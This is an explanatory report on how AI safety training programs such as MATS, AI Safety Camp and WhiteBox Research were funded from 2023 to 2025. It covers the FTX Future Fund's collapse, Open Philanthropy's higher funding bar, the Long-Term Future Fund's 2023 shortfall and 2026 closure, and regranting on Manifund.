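# Funding shortfalls and fundraising crises of AI safety training programs, 2023 to 2025

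## Who paid for AI safety training programs, and what did FTX's collapse take away?

AI safety training programs are courses, camps, fellowships and similar schemes that help people start working on preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems. Most are free to participants and depend on donors. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, became a new and unusually free-spending donor. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the fund collapsed too. From 2023 to 2025 a number of programs appealed to the public for money; some shrank or closed, and others grew. The remaining donors had their own reasons for caution, some of which predated the bankruptcy, so FTX's collapse doesn't explain all the trouble.

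The programs differ mainly in how long they last and how far they take participants toward doing research. ML Safety Scholars was a nine-week course in machine learning and technical safety for up to 100 students in the summer of 2022. ML4Good runs bootcamps that teach similar material in much less time. At AI Safety Camp, participants work on a research project under someone more experienced. MATS, called SERI MATS in its early years after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, is a fellowship. In 2022 it gave each scholar a mentor from the field for eight weeks, along with talks, workshops and contact with other researchers. Apart Research holds hackathons, which are short contests where teams attempt a piece of safety research. AI Safety Support offered one-to-one coaching and also received MATS's grants on its behalf. Funders call all of this field-building, which means bringing people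 and organizations into a field rather than doing its research.

AI safety training programs have little to sell, because many of the people they want are students or are about to leave a paying job, and any good they do goes mostly to the world at large. Donors therefore pay for the staff, teaching and venue, and must pay again for each new cohort. For example, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave MATS $1,538,000 for its third cohort after supporting the previous one in April 2022, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program*, which reproduces the text of the grant. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS 4.0* records a further $1,240,840 for the fourth. If a funder renews one cohort at a time, a program's runway, meaning how long it can keep operating on the money it has, is never much longer than a cohort, and a slow answer can do nearly as much damage as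 a refusal.

### Four funders in 2022

The largest source of money was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) chose most of its grants. Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in grants across all causes in 2022, more than in any earlier year, according to Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, which also describes open calls that led to hundreds of grants to individuals and small projects. Through 2024, Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about $257,000 and the average was $1.67 million, so a few very large grants took most of the money. Grants to training programs could be well below the median, such as the $140,382 that Open Philanthropy lists for ML4Good's bootcamps.

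The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributed money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its median AI safety grant was about $100,000, and it gave roughly $18 million in 2022, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (Skoglund and Jona, 2023). It usually held two rounds a year, so an applicant who missed one could wait months for the next. Its funding sources have since widened a little, and its 2026 grant list includes several awards funded by Moskovitz as well as Tallinn.

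The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), part of a group of donor-supported funds called EA Funds, was the usual source of small grants. Its median AI safety grant was only about $25,000, and the money often went to one person who wanted to study or do research for a few months. People who finished a training program could apply to the LTFF for money to continue, so it mattered to programs even when it did not fund them directly. It sometimes funded programs too. *April 2023* (Bergal, 2023), by Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund at the time, lists $316,000 for MATS in June 2022.

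These funders were not fully independent of one another. Open Philanthropy supplied a little under half of the LTFF's money in 2022, and SFF had also given to it. MATS had support from both Open Philanthropy and the LTFF, so its two sources of funding partly overlapped.

The Future Fund brought in a second very large fortune. It launched in late February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million, and up to $1 billion, within the year, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. By mid-June the FTX Future Fund (2022) had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, by its own count. Almost half were for less than $50,000, but the 41 largest made up $109 million of the total. AI accounted for 76 grants and $20 million, or 15% of the money. Another $34 million went to effective altruism, a movement that looks for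 the most effective ways to do good and where many people in AI safety got their start. The wider FTX Foundation had given about $160 million by September.

Of those 76 AI grants, 60 came through regrantors, people to whom the fund gave budgets to award at their discretion. The FTX Future Fund (2022) announced the scheme with a first group of 21. By April there were more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and the fund had set aside over $100 million for them. Staff checked each regrantor's recommendation for conflicts of interest and possible harm, and an answer usually came within 72 hours. This suited people at the start of a career, and the fund was in effect paying for a good deal of training outside any program. Regrantors and staff made more than 30 grants for developing talent and changing careers, from $1,450 to $175,000, and regrantors gave more than 20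 university students between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer study and research, mostly on AI safety.

It also paid programs directly. Its public grant lists, as they stood in late July 2022, include the following:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $5,000,000 | Scholarships and a summer program for high school students | Fund staff |
| Non-trivial Pursuits | $1,000,000 | Help for students in planning careers on major world problems | Open call |
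| ML Safety Scholars | up to $490,000 | Nine-week summer course | Regrantor |
| AI Safety Camp | $290,000 | Part of two directors' salaries; costs of a physical camp | The fund |
| AI Safety Support | $200,000 | Coaching, events and research training | The fund |
| EffiSciences | $135,000 | Work with French students and academics on AI safety and other risks | The fund |
| Apart Research | $95,000 | Start-up costs | Regrantor |
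| Artificial Intelligence Summer Residency Program | $60,000 | Six weeks in Berkeley on AI safety | Regrantor |

Excluding the Atlas Fellowship and Non-trivial Pursuits, which covered many subjects besides AI, the other six grants total about $1.27 million, around 1% of what the Future Fund had given by June. That was a large sum for the recipients, several of which had only a few staff. The better-known programs could also draw on more than one donor. Open Philanthropy gave the Atlas Fellowship $5 million for the same scholarships and summer program, and later gave it another $1.8 million and $2 million.

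### What ended in November 2022

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. The Future Fund's team had resigned the day before in an open letter, warning of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (quoted in Fortune, 2022). Three days after that report, Fortune (2022) described the status of all the fund's grants as unclear.

Grantees who had an agreement but had not yet been paid lost the money at once. If the agreement was binding, they could file a claim as unsecured creditors of the bankrupt company, but there might be nothing left for them after FTX's customers made their claims.

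In dollar terms, the larger loss was probably money that nobody had yet promised. Skoglund and Jona estimate that funding for longtermist causes, which aim to protect the far future and include AI safety, fell by several hundred million dollars a year. They offer their observations as "hot takes", and this figure compares 2023 with what people had expected a year earlier, not with any budget. If AI had kept its 15% share of the Future Fund's giving, it would have lost tens of millions a year, and training programs a good deal less. The money was uncertain even before the bankruptcy. The FTX Future Fund had described regranting as a six-month trial. It had funded 4% of the more than 1,700 applications to its open call, found the call a poor use of staff time and planned no new one in the next couple of months. A program that counted on a second grant in 2023 was relying on the fund's enthusiasm,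 not on a contract. That was fairly natural in the summer of 2022, and organizers who hired on that basis had a real shortfall to cover.

Other programs still had some of the FTX money they had received, but did not know whether they would have to return it. AI Safety Camp was among those with frozen FTX money. An organization in that position has less runway than its bank balance would normally provide. Asking new donors for money is also awkward, because they may wonder whether their gifts will end up with FTX's creditors.

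Soon after FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy invited applications from affected grantees working in its own funding areas. Grantees could apply if they had never received their funds, or if they had received them but wanted to set them aside for creditors or depositors. Open Philanthropy did not yet know how it would treat the second group and asked them not to assume that it would pay.

### Open Philanthropy raises its bar

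The most important reaction came from Open Philanthropy, the remaining donor. In November it paused most new longtermist commitments, including those for AI safety, for what it hoped would be about a month. It said it would honor existing commitments, still consider urgent requests, and protect its core grantees from costly disruption. It also announced that it would raise its funding bar, the lowest rating at which it would fund an application.

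FTX's collapse was only one of Open Philanthropy's reasons to raise its funding bar. With the Future Fund gone, more projects would compete for the same money. Open Philanthropy's available capital had also fallen over the previous year, partly because Meta's share price had dropped, while the longtermist community and Open Philanthropy's rate of spending had both been growing. The bar would therefore probably have risen somewhat even if FTX had survived, but the bankruptcy made the rise sharper and more sudden.

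Readers of the announcement disagreed about what should happen to the stranded projects. One suggested asking the former Future Fund team which grants they were most enthusiastic about and funding those, since they had already been evaluated. The same reader argued that talent and ideas had not changed, so each remaining dollar should now go further. Another thought FTX's willingness to pay proved little, and that three months of funding to wind down would be better than supporting weak projects for years.

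The pause lifted around the end of December. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023), by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, describes how the organization set its new bar for funding. Team leads ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX-linked funders had made. To compare two grants, they asked which they would keep if they could make only one. They could also split a grant, so that its first million dollars might rank far above its second. Karnofsky then merged the rankings and divided the list into tiers.

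At a real return of 5% a year, a foundation that spends about 8% of its starting capital annually runs out in roughly 20 years, while one that spends 5.5% lasts about 50. Open Philanthropy chose a bar that let its spending double before reaching the rate that would exhaust its capital in 20 years. It would fund everything in tier 4 or better, and tier 5 only under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate. About 40% of the dollars in its own longtermist grants over those 18 months would have passed at tier 4, and about 70% at tier 5. Karnofsky gave 55% as a reasonable single estimate.

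Roughly 45% of the money Open Philanthropy had recently given would not have met its new standard. This was not a cut in total spending. Karnofsky expected longtermist funding to stay flat or rise in the coming years because so many more good projects lacked a funder. Training programs faced stiffer competition for a budget that was holding steady or growing. The pause also had exceptions, since the grants for MATS's third cohort date from November 2022, the same month Open Philanthropy announced the pause.

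Organizers could not tell where they stood, because Open Philanthropy defined its funding bar by reference to particular past grants and did not publish the tiers. A commenter who worked on starting new charities complained that this made it hard to design a project Open Philanthropy would fund and discouraged potential founders. Others answered that a public list would make whole organizations look second-rate because of one grant. Several grantees volunteered to have their own tiers published. One of them, Jonas Vollmer of the Atlas Fellowship, withdrew his offer a few days later because he expected people to misread the result. Karnofsky confirmed that he expected more grants than usual to be discontinued, with time for organizations to plan around the change.

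In 2023, Open Philanthropy also moved from giving the LTFF direct grants to matching donations, promising to add a set sum for each dollar that others gave. Skoglund and Jona report that the match was limited to $3.5 million and that the change contributed to the LTFF's shortage that year.

### Clawback

A clawback is a demand by a bankrupt company's estate for the return of money the company paid out before it failed. Clawbacks are meant to protect fairness among creditors by preventing a company that sees bankruptcy coming from paying its friends and leaving everyone else with nothing.

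US law gave the FTX estate two main ways to recover payments. A preference claim covers payments made in the 90 days before the filing, roughly from mid-August 2022. A fraudulent conveyance claim goes back as far as two years, but the estate has to show more. It must show either that the company moved money to keep it from creditors, or that the company was insolvent, or became so through the payment, and got less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return. That last test is a problem for charities because a donor gets back nothing that a creditor could use, however honest the recipient and however good the work.

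Many grants had come from the FTX Foundation, a separate nonprofit that was not among the 134 entities in the bankruptcy filing. This protected grantees less than they hoped, because the estate can sometimes recover money from later recipients after it has passed through an intermediary. A later recipient has a defense if it gave value for the money in good faith, without knowing that the transfer could be challenged. A camp's cook or landlord would very likely qualify, but it was much less clear whether the camp itself would. Lawyers who looked at the question in November 2022 disagreed about how much danger small grantees were in.

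The FTX estate had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations and started with the largest. By 2024 it had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to court. Effective Ventures made one of the biggest repayments. It was then the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism and of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers in AI safety and other fields. It paid $26,786,503, equal to everything its British and American charities had received from FTX in 2022. The British share was $4.3 million, according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform's estate* (2024). Effective Ventures said the payment used only money that had come from FTX or that donors had knowingly given for the settlement, so its projects could tell new supporters that their gifts would not go to the estate. It also announced it would spin those projects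 off into separate organizations.

Small grantees mostly fared better. The estate's lawyers concluded that pursuing the smallest donations would cost more than it recovered, although many recipients of less than $50,000 received demand letters. The estate had until November 2024 to file claims in court, and it appears not to have sought an extension. After that date, a US grantee was probably safe if the estate had not filed a complaint against it and it had not agreed to extend the deadline. Grantees abroad may have to wait longer, since the estate could in principle sue under local law. One in New Zealand expected a six-year limit.

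## Why did the Long-Term Future Fund run short in 2023, and what became of it?

Bergal reports that the LTFF had $992,870 in reserve on July 3, 2023, enough for about one month at that spring's spending rate of about $1 million a month. The managers wanted to raise at least $10 million for the coming year. In the meantime, they put on hold roughly the lowest-rated 40% of applications that had passed their funding bar, which they had already raised at the end of 2022. People leaving training programs who hoped for a few months' stipend now depended on how much donors gave the fund that autumn.

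### More applications and fewer donations

The fund had grown very fast. In 2020 it received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. These figures come from *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023), which Bergal wrote as she prepared to step down as chair. One cause of the growth was her decision to replace three application rounds a year with a form that was always open. She thought this brought in good projects that other funders would have missed, but it also gave a handful of part-time managers, most of them working three to ten hours a week, constant deadlines. FTX's collapse then brought more applications, and the general lack of money made each decision harder.

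Applications averaged 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. Many of the new ones came from people who had just finished MATS and wanted to continue their projects, so the growth of MATS added to the LTFF's costs. The fund's main appeal, which Linch (2023) posted on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, quotes fund manager Oliver Habryka on these applications. He found them urgent and better than usual. (Linch is the forum name of Linchuan Zhang, another manager, who wrote the appeal with Caleb Parikh, the head of EA Funds.)

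Meanwhile donations fell. By the summer of 2023 the fund could expect about $120,000 a month from donors other than Open Philanthropy. Linch blames a bad year for technology shares and cryptocurrency, and competition from other organizations left short of money by FTX's collapse. The fund had also been spending more than it took in for some time. In 2022 it received $7.4 million and gave out between $10 million and $12 million, depending on which of the managers' figures is used. Even if donations had held steady, it would have needed either more money or a higher bar for grants in 2023.

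### Open Philanthropy's match

The match that replaced Open Philanthropy's fixed grants began in August 2023. Open Philanthropy would add $2 for every $1 that other donors gave over the next six months, up to $3.5 million. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which belongs to the same group and pays for community-building, got the same offer.

The stated aim was to make the funds more independent of Open Philanthropy. The chairs of both funds worked there, and one of its managers sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds. Caleb Parikh, who announced the change as calebp in *EA Funds organisational update*, wrote that both sides had become keener on a separate grantmaker after the FTX Future Fund shut down. Applicants might then depend less on one funder and feel freer to disagree with it. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy added that the match was meant to give more influence to people who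 had judged the funds for themselves, and that nobody should take it as a strong endorsement. The match excluded gifts from very large donors, such as any funder giving the two funds a combined total of more than $5 million a year, because Open Philanthropy did not want the funds to swap one dominant supporter for another.

The move to matching probably affected the timing of the money more than the amount. The managers disagree on Open Philanthropy's share of the fund's 2022 income of $7.4 million. Linch puts it at 40%, or about $3.0 million, and Bergal at about 45%, or $3.3 million. Neither explains the difference, and they may have counted different gifts. On either figure, the match could have brought the LTFF more in six months than Open Philanthropy gave in all of 2022. Even if donations had stayed at $120,000 a month, the match would have come to $1.44 million over six months, not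 far below half of what Open Philanthropy gave in 2022 ($1.5 million to $1.7 million).

The larger drop was in giving by other donors. If Open Philanthropy supplied 40% to 45% of the 2022 total, other donors supplied over $4 million, or roughly $350,000 a month. By mid-2023 they were giving about a third of that. The 2022 figure may include a few institutional gifts that nobody expected to recur, so the fall among ordinary donors could be smaller. The match did make planning harder than a fixed grant would have, because the managers could not know its size until they knew how many donors had answered the appeal.

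In September 2023, a reader asked why Open Philanthropy didn't fund the LTFF's on-hold grants if they were so good. Open Philanthropy had plenty of money, but the replies in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023) were mostly about its lack of staff to review applications. Habryka said it was not set up to make so many small grants. The LTFF was making about 250 a year with the equivalent of one and a half full-time employees. Bergal, who worked at both organizations, guessed that only about 10% of the LTFF's stronger applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy. At the time, Open Philanthropy had no open application for technical safety research and only one person working full-time on such grants. Bergal thought it might still fund some of the MATS scholars.

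The hold also lengthened the fund's already slow response times. The median from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days. In September Zhang put the median at about a month and the average at about two months, which he called "obviously very bad". Managers were waiting for donations before answering some applicants and trying to place others with different funders. They also took longer to discuss borderline cases because each one now mattered more. One reader pointed out that the fund still promised an answer within eight weeks on its website, and doubted that an organization that struggled with the basics should be the alternative to Open Philanthropy. Habryka thought this was unfair to a fund whose volume had grown about fivefold in a year or two. The head of AI Safety Support was among the unhappy applicants who had waited for a decision, and later cited experience with EA Funds as a significant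 reason for closing the organization.

### The six-month sum

The appeal asked for a specific amount, and the arithmetic behind it shows why the ceiling on the match mattered.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grants for six months at $1 million a month | $6.0 million |
| Share of EA Funds' operating costs | $0.2 million |
| **Total wanted** | **$6.2 million** |
| Expected from donors without an appeal | $0.7 million |
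| Open Philanthropy's match on that | $1.4 million |
| **Total expected** | **$2.1 million** |
| **Missing** | **$4.1 million** |

To fill the gap, donors needed to give another $2 million on top of the $0.7 million that the fund already expected. Open Philanthropy would add two dollars for every dollar donated, up to $3.5 million, so it would match only the first $1.75 million of donations. The expected $0.7 million would use up $1.4 million of the match and leave $2.1 million. The next $1.05 million from donors would bring in the rest of the match, adding $3.15 million in total. Donors would have to supply the remaining $0.95 million alone. Without the cap, about $1.4 million in extra donations would have filled the gap.

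In August, calebp had told donors that another $1.27 million would be enough, but that earlier estimate wrongly assumed every dollar would be matched. By his own figures for income and spending, the fund needed nearly $1.8 million.

By September 13 the fund had about $1.1 million in cash and firm promises, or $3.3 million with the match. That was enough to spend about $550,000 a month, a little over half its target. Linch wrote that the LTFF was no longer very short of money for the next six months, though it could still make good use of another $450,000 a month. It needed about $650,000 more to claim the rest of the match, and raised it by December 21, more than a month before the deadline.

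At least one potential donor held back because they suspected that AI safety work in practice helps companies build more powerful AI. Commenting on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, they said they would otherwise have sent $300,000 to $400,000 that day. With the match, the fund would have received around $1 million. Several managers replied, but Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) admit in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the managers could not offer any firm assurance that their grants did no harm.

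### What each level of funding would buy

The Long-Term Future Fund published a list of fictional grants in August 2023 to show donors what an extra dollar would do. A lead investigator scores each real application from −5 to +5, other managers sometimes score it too, and the fund approves it if the average is above a threshold. Parikh ranked all the applications from the previous six months by score, then added up their costs from the top down to see how far any given budget would reach. He and Zhang picked applications at random from each band of the ranking and blended them into the fictional grants.

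| Budget for six months | Threshold | An invented grant that this budget would add |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | above 2.9 | Four months' pay for a key contractor at a leading AI safety institution ($40,000) |
| $1 million | above 2.9 | Four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety ($7,500) |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher ($75,000) |
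| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year for a computer science PhD whose earlier grant to study machine learning safety had led to little ($85,000) |
| $10 million | below 2.0 | A philosophy master's degree for a student who had written a thesis on existential risk ($12,000) |

The fund's threshold was about 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 in August. Managers carefully scored only applications near the threshold, so the scores are less precise than they look. The list still gives a fair idea of which applicants missed out on funding each time the threshold rose.

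Applicants with only introductory experience lost out before the summer shortage. Zhang describes a common type of applicant as a student or recent graduate from a very good university who has been to some reading groups and wants a stipend to take an AI safety course or try independent research. Unless something else stood out, he thought the typical application of this kind would have been just above the funding bar before November 2022 and a bit below it afterwards. The summer shortage left these applicants further below the bar, but they had already been below it for eight months. The people at risk in the summer were a stronger group, including some who already had a mentor and a research project.

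Readers seem to have liked the fund's candor. One donor who had considered giving elsewhere decided to stay, and a software developer concluded that their own work was probably not worth funding. The managers published a list of narrow rejections later in 2023, but by the following spring the funding bar had fallen so far that Zhang and colleagues advised donors to read it as a list of narrow acceptances. A later list of borderline cases included a $50,000 project to find and train people in Southeast Asia, proposed by a fictional organization that had grown from 20 active members to more than 250. A reader complained that the list did not show which cases had passed.

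### Was $100 in September worth $140 in December?

Donors who planned to give at the end of the year wanted to know how much less useful their donations would be if they waited. In the comments on Linch's appeal, Parikh gave his gut impression that $100 immediately was about as useful to the fund as $140 in three months, or $350 in six.

The match accounts for most of the six-month figure. A donor who gave $100 in September put $300 into the fund, while the same gift in March, after the offer had ended, would add only $100. Without the match, Parikh's estimate puts the loss from a six-month delay at about 17%. The match doesn't explain the three-month figure, because it would still be running in December. That figure implies that the fund could do 40% more good per dollar in September than in December.

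One commenter did not believe the claimed 40% return in three months. That is 160% a year even without compounding, and the commenter argued that at such a rate regular donors should be giving early or taking out loans. Most of the grants were stipends for six to twelve months, so the commenter suggested that the fund pay each researcher half at once and the rest after the December donations came in. It could then support 14 people instead of 10, which the commenter thought was worth some inconvenience.

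Zhang answered that the inconvenience was severe. Living on a 12-month grant was already hard, and people with only three months of money would spend much of that time looking for jobs. Some would leave for universities or companies. Project leaders would struggle to hire, and graduate students could not easily take funding for part of a semester. He also changed the comparison to $100 in the bank against $140 that a donor might give one day but had not mentioned to the fund, because the managers could not plan around money they did not know about. If a donor made a firm promise, the fund could probably borrow against it. The critic immediately accepted choosing the $100 in that comparison, but noted that Parikh had answered a different question.

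I think the critic had the stronger argument, judging by another comment. A third person offered to give to the LTFF immediately if EA Funds would pass 120% of the sum to its Animal Welfare Fund in December. Zhang kept the offer in reserve and hoped for cheaper ones. If the fund could borrow money for three months at 20%, its managers had no reason to put the cost of the delay at 40%. The managers were right, though, that later donations would do less good. The fund's bar for grants peaked around September and then fell, so a dollar that arrived in winter did go to lower-rated work.

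### Two payout reports compared

The best evidence of the shortage's effects comes from the fund's own accounts. Bergal covers the 16 months to April 2023, and Zhang and colleagues cover the next 11 months.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | $13.0 million | $6.29 million |
| Recommended per month | $813,000 | $572,000 |
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
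| Grants paid per month | 20.4 | 12.8 |
| Average grant paid | $37,200 | $38,000 |
| Accepted, excluding desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |
| Accepted, including desk rejections | 37.4% | 19.3% |

(A desk rejection is one that the fund makes without a full evaluation.)

Monthly spending fell by 30%, while the acceptance rate fell by about half. The average grant stayed about the same size, so the managers were making fewer grants rather than smaller ones. They were also deciding on more applications each month. Parikh wrote that the fund had evaluated more than 1,000 in the 16 months to April 2023, or at least 62 a month. In the next 11 months it decided on 825, or 75 a month. The number of people applying may not have risen, since about 74 applications a month had arrived in the earlier period and some of the later decisions may have cleared a backlog. With 30% less money and up to a fifth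 more decisions a month, the acceptance rate could have dropped by about 40% even if the applications were as good as before.

The fund seems to have spent less because it had less money, rather than because it saw less worth funding. In September 2023 the managers thought they could afford about $550,000 a month, close to the $572,000 a month they recommended over the whole period. They were also holding applications that they wanted to fund. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager, had looked at a batch of AI safety applications that summer and wanted to fund a third to a half of them, a much higher share than the money allowed.

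The funding bar gives a rough check on application quality. Bergal estimates that the early 2023 bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made before the bar rose. If applications arrived at the monthly rates she reports, a 50% acceptance rate over the 16 months implies about 57% before the rise and 41% after it. Holding back the lowest-rated 40% of the grants that cleared the early 2023 bar would lower the rate to 24%, almost exactly the actual figure. But the fund did not hold back that much for all 11 months, and by spring 2024 the bar had returned to about its early 2023 level. With equally good applications, the average acceptance rate should have been between 24% and 41%, and the actual rate was at the very bottom of that range.

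So the average application may have got a little worse. The managers wrote in August 2023 that quality was unusually high, but they were asking for donations at the time. Both could be true if the fund received more strong applications and more weak ones. The managers also became stricter about mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, because other funders and employers had become interested in it. They desk-rejected a smaller share of applications (19%, down from 25%), which probably sent more hopeless ones to full evaluation and lowered the 23.7% figure. None of this looks large enough to have mattered as much as the shortage of money.

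Training programs got money from the fund mostly toward the end of this period. The full grant list in Zhang, Parikh and colleagues includes $61,460 in December 2023 for WhiteBox Research to try out a training program in Manila. In March 2024 the fund gave $103,822 to PIBBSS, whose fellowship draws on parallels between natural and artificial intelligence, and $272,800 to Apart Research for its research sprints and fellowships. Apart's application for funding in 2025 was rejected. The list shows no grant of that size to a training program between May and November 2023. At least 16 of the public grants, worth about $477,000, went to people for work connected to MATS. Even in its leanest year, the fund remained an important next source of funding for MATS scholars.

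### From recovery to closure

The LTFF came out of the shortage with somewhat firmer management. Parikh took over as chair and Zhang joined full-time. Both had said in 2023 that the fund needed institutional donors and a longer runway. It is not clear that the fund ever got either. In late 2024, the LTFF's *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* argued that the fund needed well over $1 million a year to do its job, enough to support about ten people. In 2023 the managers had hoped to spend $1 million a month. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the later one was a minimum and the earlier one an ideal, but the managers had clearly lowered their ambitions.

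The LTFF also expected to make fewer grants to people at the very start of their careers, because courses such as BlueDot Impact's and fellowships such as MATS now served them, usually with better mentoring than a lone grantee could get. It expected to give more to people in mid-career and to people who had already trained and could do useful research. By then, more than two-thirds of the scholars in a typical MATS cohort were applying to the LTFF, many with strong applications.

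The separation from Open Philanthropy was never complete. Open Philanthropy's *EA Funds operating expenses 2025* (2025) records two grants totaling $602,000, mainly to pay staff who handled operations and grant logistics. EA Funds also merged with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), from which it had split in 2020. EA Funds planned to use the merger to hire dedicated fundraisers, who could have helped the LTFF in 2023, and acknowledged that merging meant more centralization.

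The LTFF announced its closure on August 11, 2026, according to the EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). It held about $3.7 million, nearly four times its reserve during the July 2023 shortfall. Parikh explains the reasons for the closure in the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, though he speaks only for himself and warns that the other managers might not agree with all of them.

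He began by noting that hardly anyone else made grants for AI safety in 2017, whereas by 2026 several funders were making large numbers of them, with billions of dollars more expected from employees of AI companies. He thought the field lacked the ability to notice important ideas that others had overlooked and act on them quickly, and that time for evaluating applications was not the main obstacle to using the money well. He doubted that full-time grantmakers were well placed to develop this ability, because they spend too little time building organizations or doing research. The LTFF had tried to avoid this problem by relying on people with other jobs, but those people now had other things they would rather do. Habryka, for instance, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform where several donors fund projects together.

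The merger had also made the work less attractive. Some of the grants Parikh was most excited about, such as those to individuals, to companies or for work close to politics, created legal or reputational risks for CEA. They took up a lot of time, and he found himself considering only grants CEA could comfortably handle. He thought CEA's trade-off was reasonable, but he didn't want to make it himself.

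The managers closed the fund rather than pass it to a new team because they believed that donors had trusted them in particular, and that different people should not inherit its name and reputation. Up to three-quarters of the balance, about $2.8 million, goes to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, where Parikh and Habryka help decide. The other quarter, about $0.9 million, goes to the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched the same day. One commenter approved of the plan but pointed out that in such a small field, much of the money would inevitably go to friends and former colleagues of the people awarding it.

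According to EA Funds, the LTFF made more than 820 grants over its lifetime, worth just under $35 million. The two payout reports cover about half of that, $17.5 million over 27 months. The managers plan to award the last of the money in a final round in late 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026).

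## How does fundraising on Manifund work, and what did smaller programs raise there?

In the summer of 2023, while the LTFF was putting applications on hold, programs without a large backer could also ask for money in public, usually on Manifund. Manifund is a charity and website that grew out of the prediction-market company Manifold, and by November 2026 it had sent $18 million to 520 projects of all kinds. Small training programs could get a useful start on the site, but the sums were modest and usually depended on one donor.

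### One request from start to finish

An organizer writes a public proposal, sets a funding goal, a minimum and a deadline, and signs a grant agreement. Donors offer money, and the project gets paid if the offers reach the minimum by the deadline. Otherwise the donors keep their money, so they don't fund a program that has too little to run. Manifund staff check that the project is legal, genuine and compatible with the charity's mission before they release the money to the organizer's account on the site.

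One early request came from WhiteBox Research, a new group of three people in Manila. Its proposal, *1.9 FTE for 9 months to pilot a training program in Manila*, described an eight-week course in mechanistic interpretability for 10 to 15 people, who would then enter hackathons and try to solve open research problems. The founders asked for $73,460 for nine months, or at least $34,700 for a six-month version.

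A reader named Gaurav Yadav thought the team would carry out its plans, but doubted that one person with experience in the subject could mentor 10 to 15 beginners. He also wondered whether people in the region would get more from a visit to Berkeley. The founders replied that many people could not afford the trip, and said they would find an outside research adviser. Renan Araujo, who had run a talent search in Brazil, followed the exchange and then gave $12,000. He liked that the program would be the only one in a large region, and thought the field would learn something even if it failed. He shared Yadav's worry about mentors, and added that graduates might make AI more capable rather than safer.

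Araujo hoped that others would add at least $23,000, which would have brought WhiteBox to its minimum. The payment record of co-founder Brian Tan shows four other gifts totaling $420, none above $150. WhiteBox raised $12,420 in all, 36% of the stated minimum, and 97% of it came from Araujo.

Manifund paid out anyway. WhiteBox had written that it would take any amount and adjust its plans, so the minimum it entered in the form was presumably lower than the $34,700 in its text. The rule protects donors only if organizers enter the amount they need, and organizers short of money have a reason to enter less.

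WhiteBox was able to run the program because of a $61,460 grant from the LTFF, which came through in November. The LTFF and Manifund money together came to about what WhiteBox had first asked for. The Manifund money covered some salaries over the winter and running costs until late March. The program received 53 applications and accepted 13 people, 10 of whom went on from the training phase to guided research.

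### Regrantors and their budgets

Araujo was a regrantor, someone who gives out grants from other people's money. Manifund copied this arrangement from the FTX Future Fund's 2022 scheme, on a much smaller scale. In May 2023 an anonymous donor known as "D" offered about $1.5 million to fund regrantors of D's own choosing. Manifund's review of 2023 describes five of them, with budgets of up to about $400,000 each from a pool of $1.4 million. Manifund chose another 11 itself, with about $50,000 each from a pool of $400,000, which it funded mainly out of a general grant from SFF. In the first month it also raised two budgets by $50,000 each, according to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*.

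The size of these budgets helps explain WhiteBox's result. Araujo joined as one of the smaller regrantors, and $12,000 was about a quarter of a typical budget for that group. Covering WhiteBox's whole minimum would have used most of such a budget.

Regrantors with larger budgets were often too busy to look for projects, and much of their money was still unspent in December. Several then recommended grants at once. Their recommendations exceeded the budget, and Manifund turned down two it would otherwise have approved. An applicant with a regrantor's support therefore still had some reason to wait for the payment before hiring anyone. Manifund can veto any grant, though it expects to defer to regrantors in most cases. It applies a stricter standard when a regrantor is involved in the project, and regrantors generally cannot use their budgets to pay their own salaries.

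For 2024, Longterm Wiki's *Funding Program* gives a total of $1.4 million, but the individual budgets add up to about $1.575 million. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, regrantors had given $5.1 million by June 2026, including $2.0 million in the cycle that began in April 2025. That leaves $3.1 million for 2023 and 2024. The 2023 pools account for $1.8 million of this, so actual spending in 2024 was probably nearer $1.3 million.

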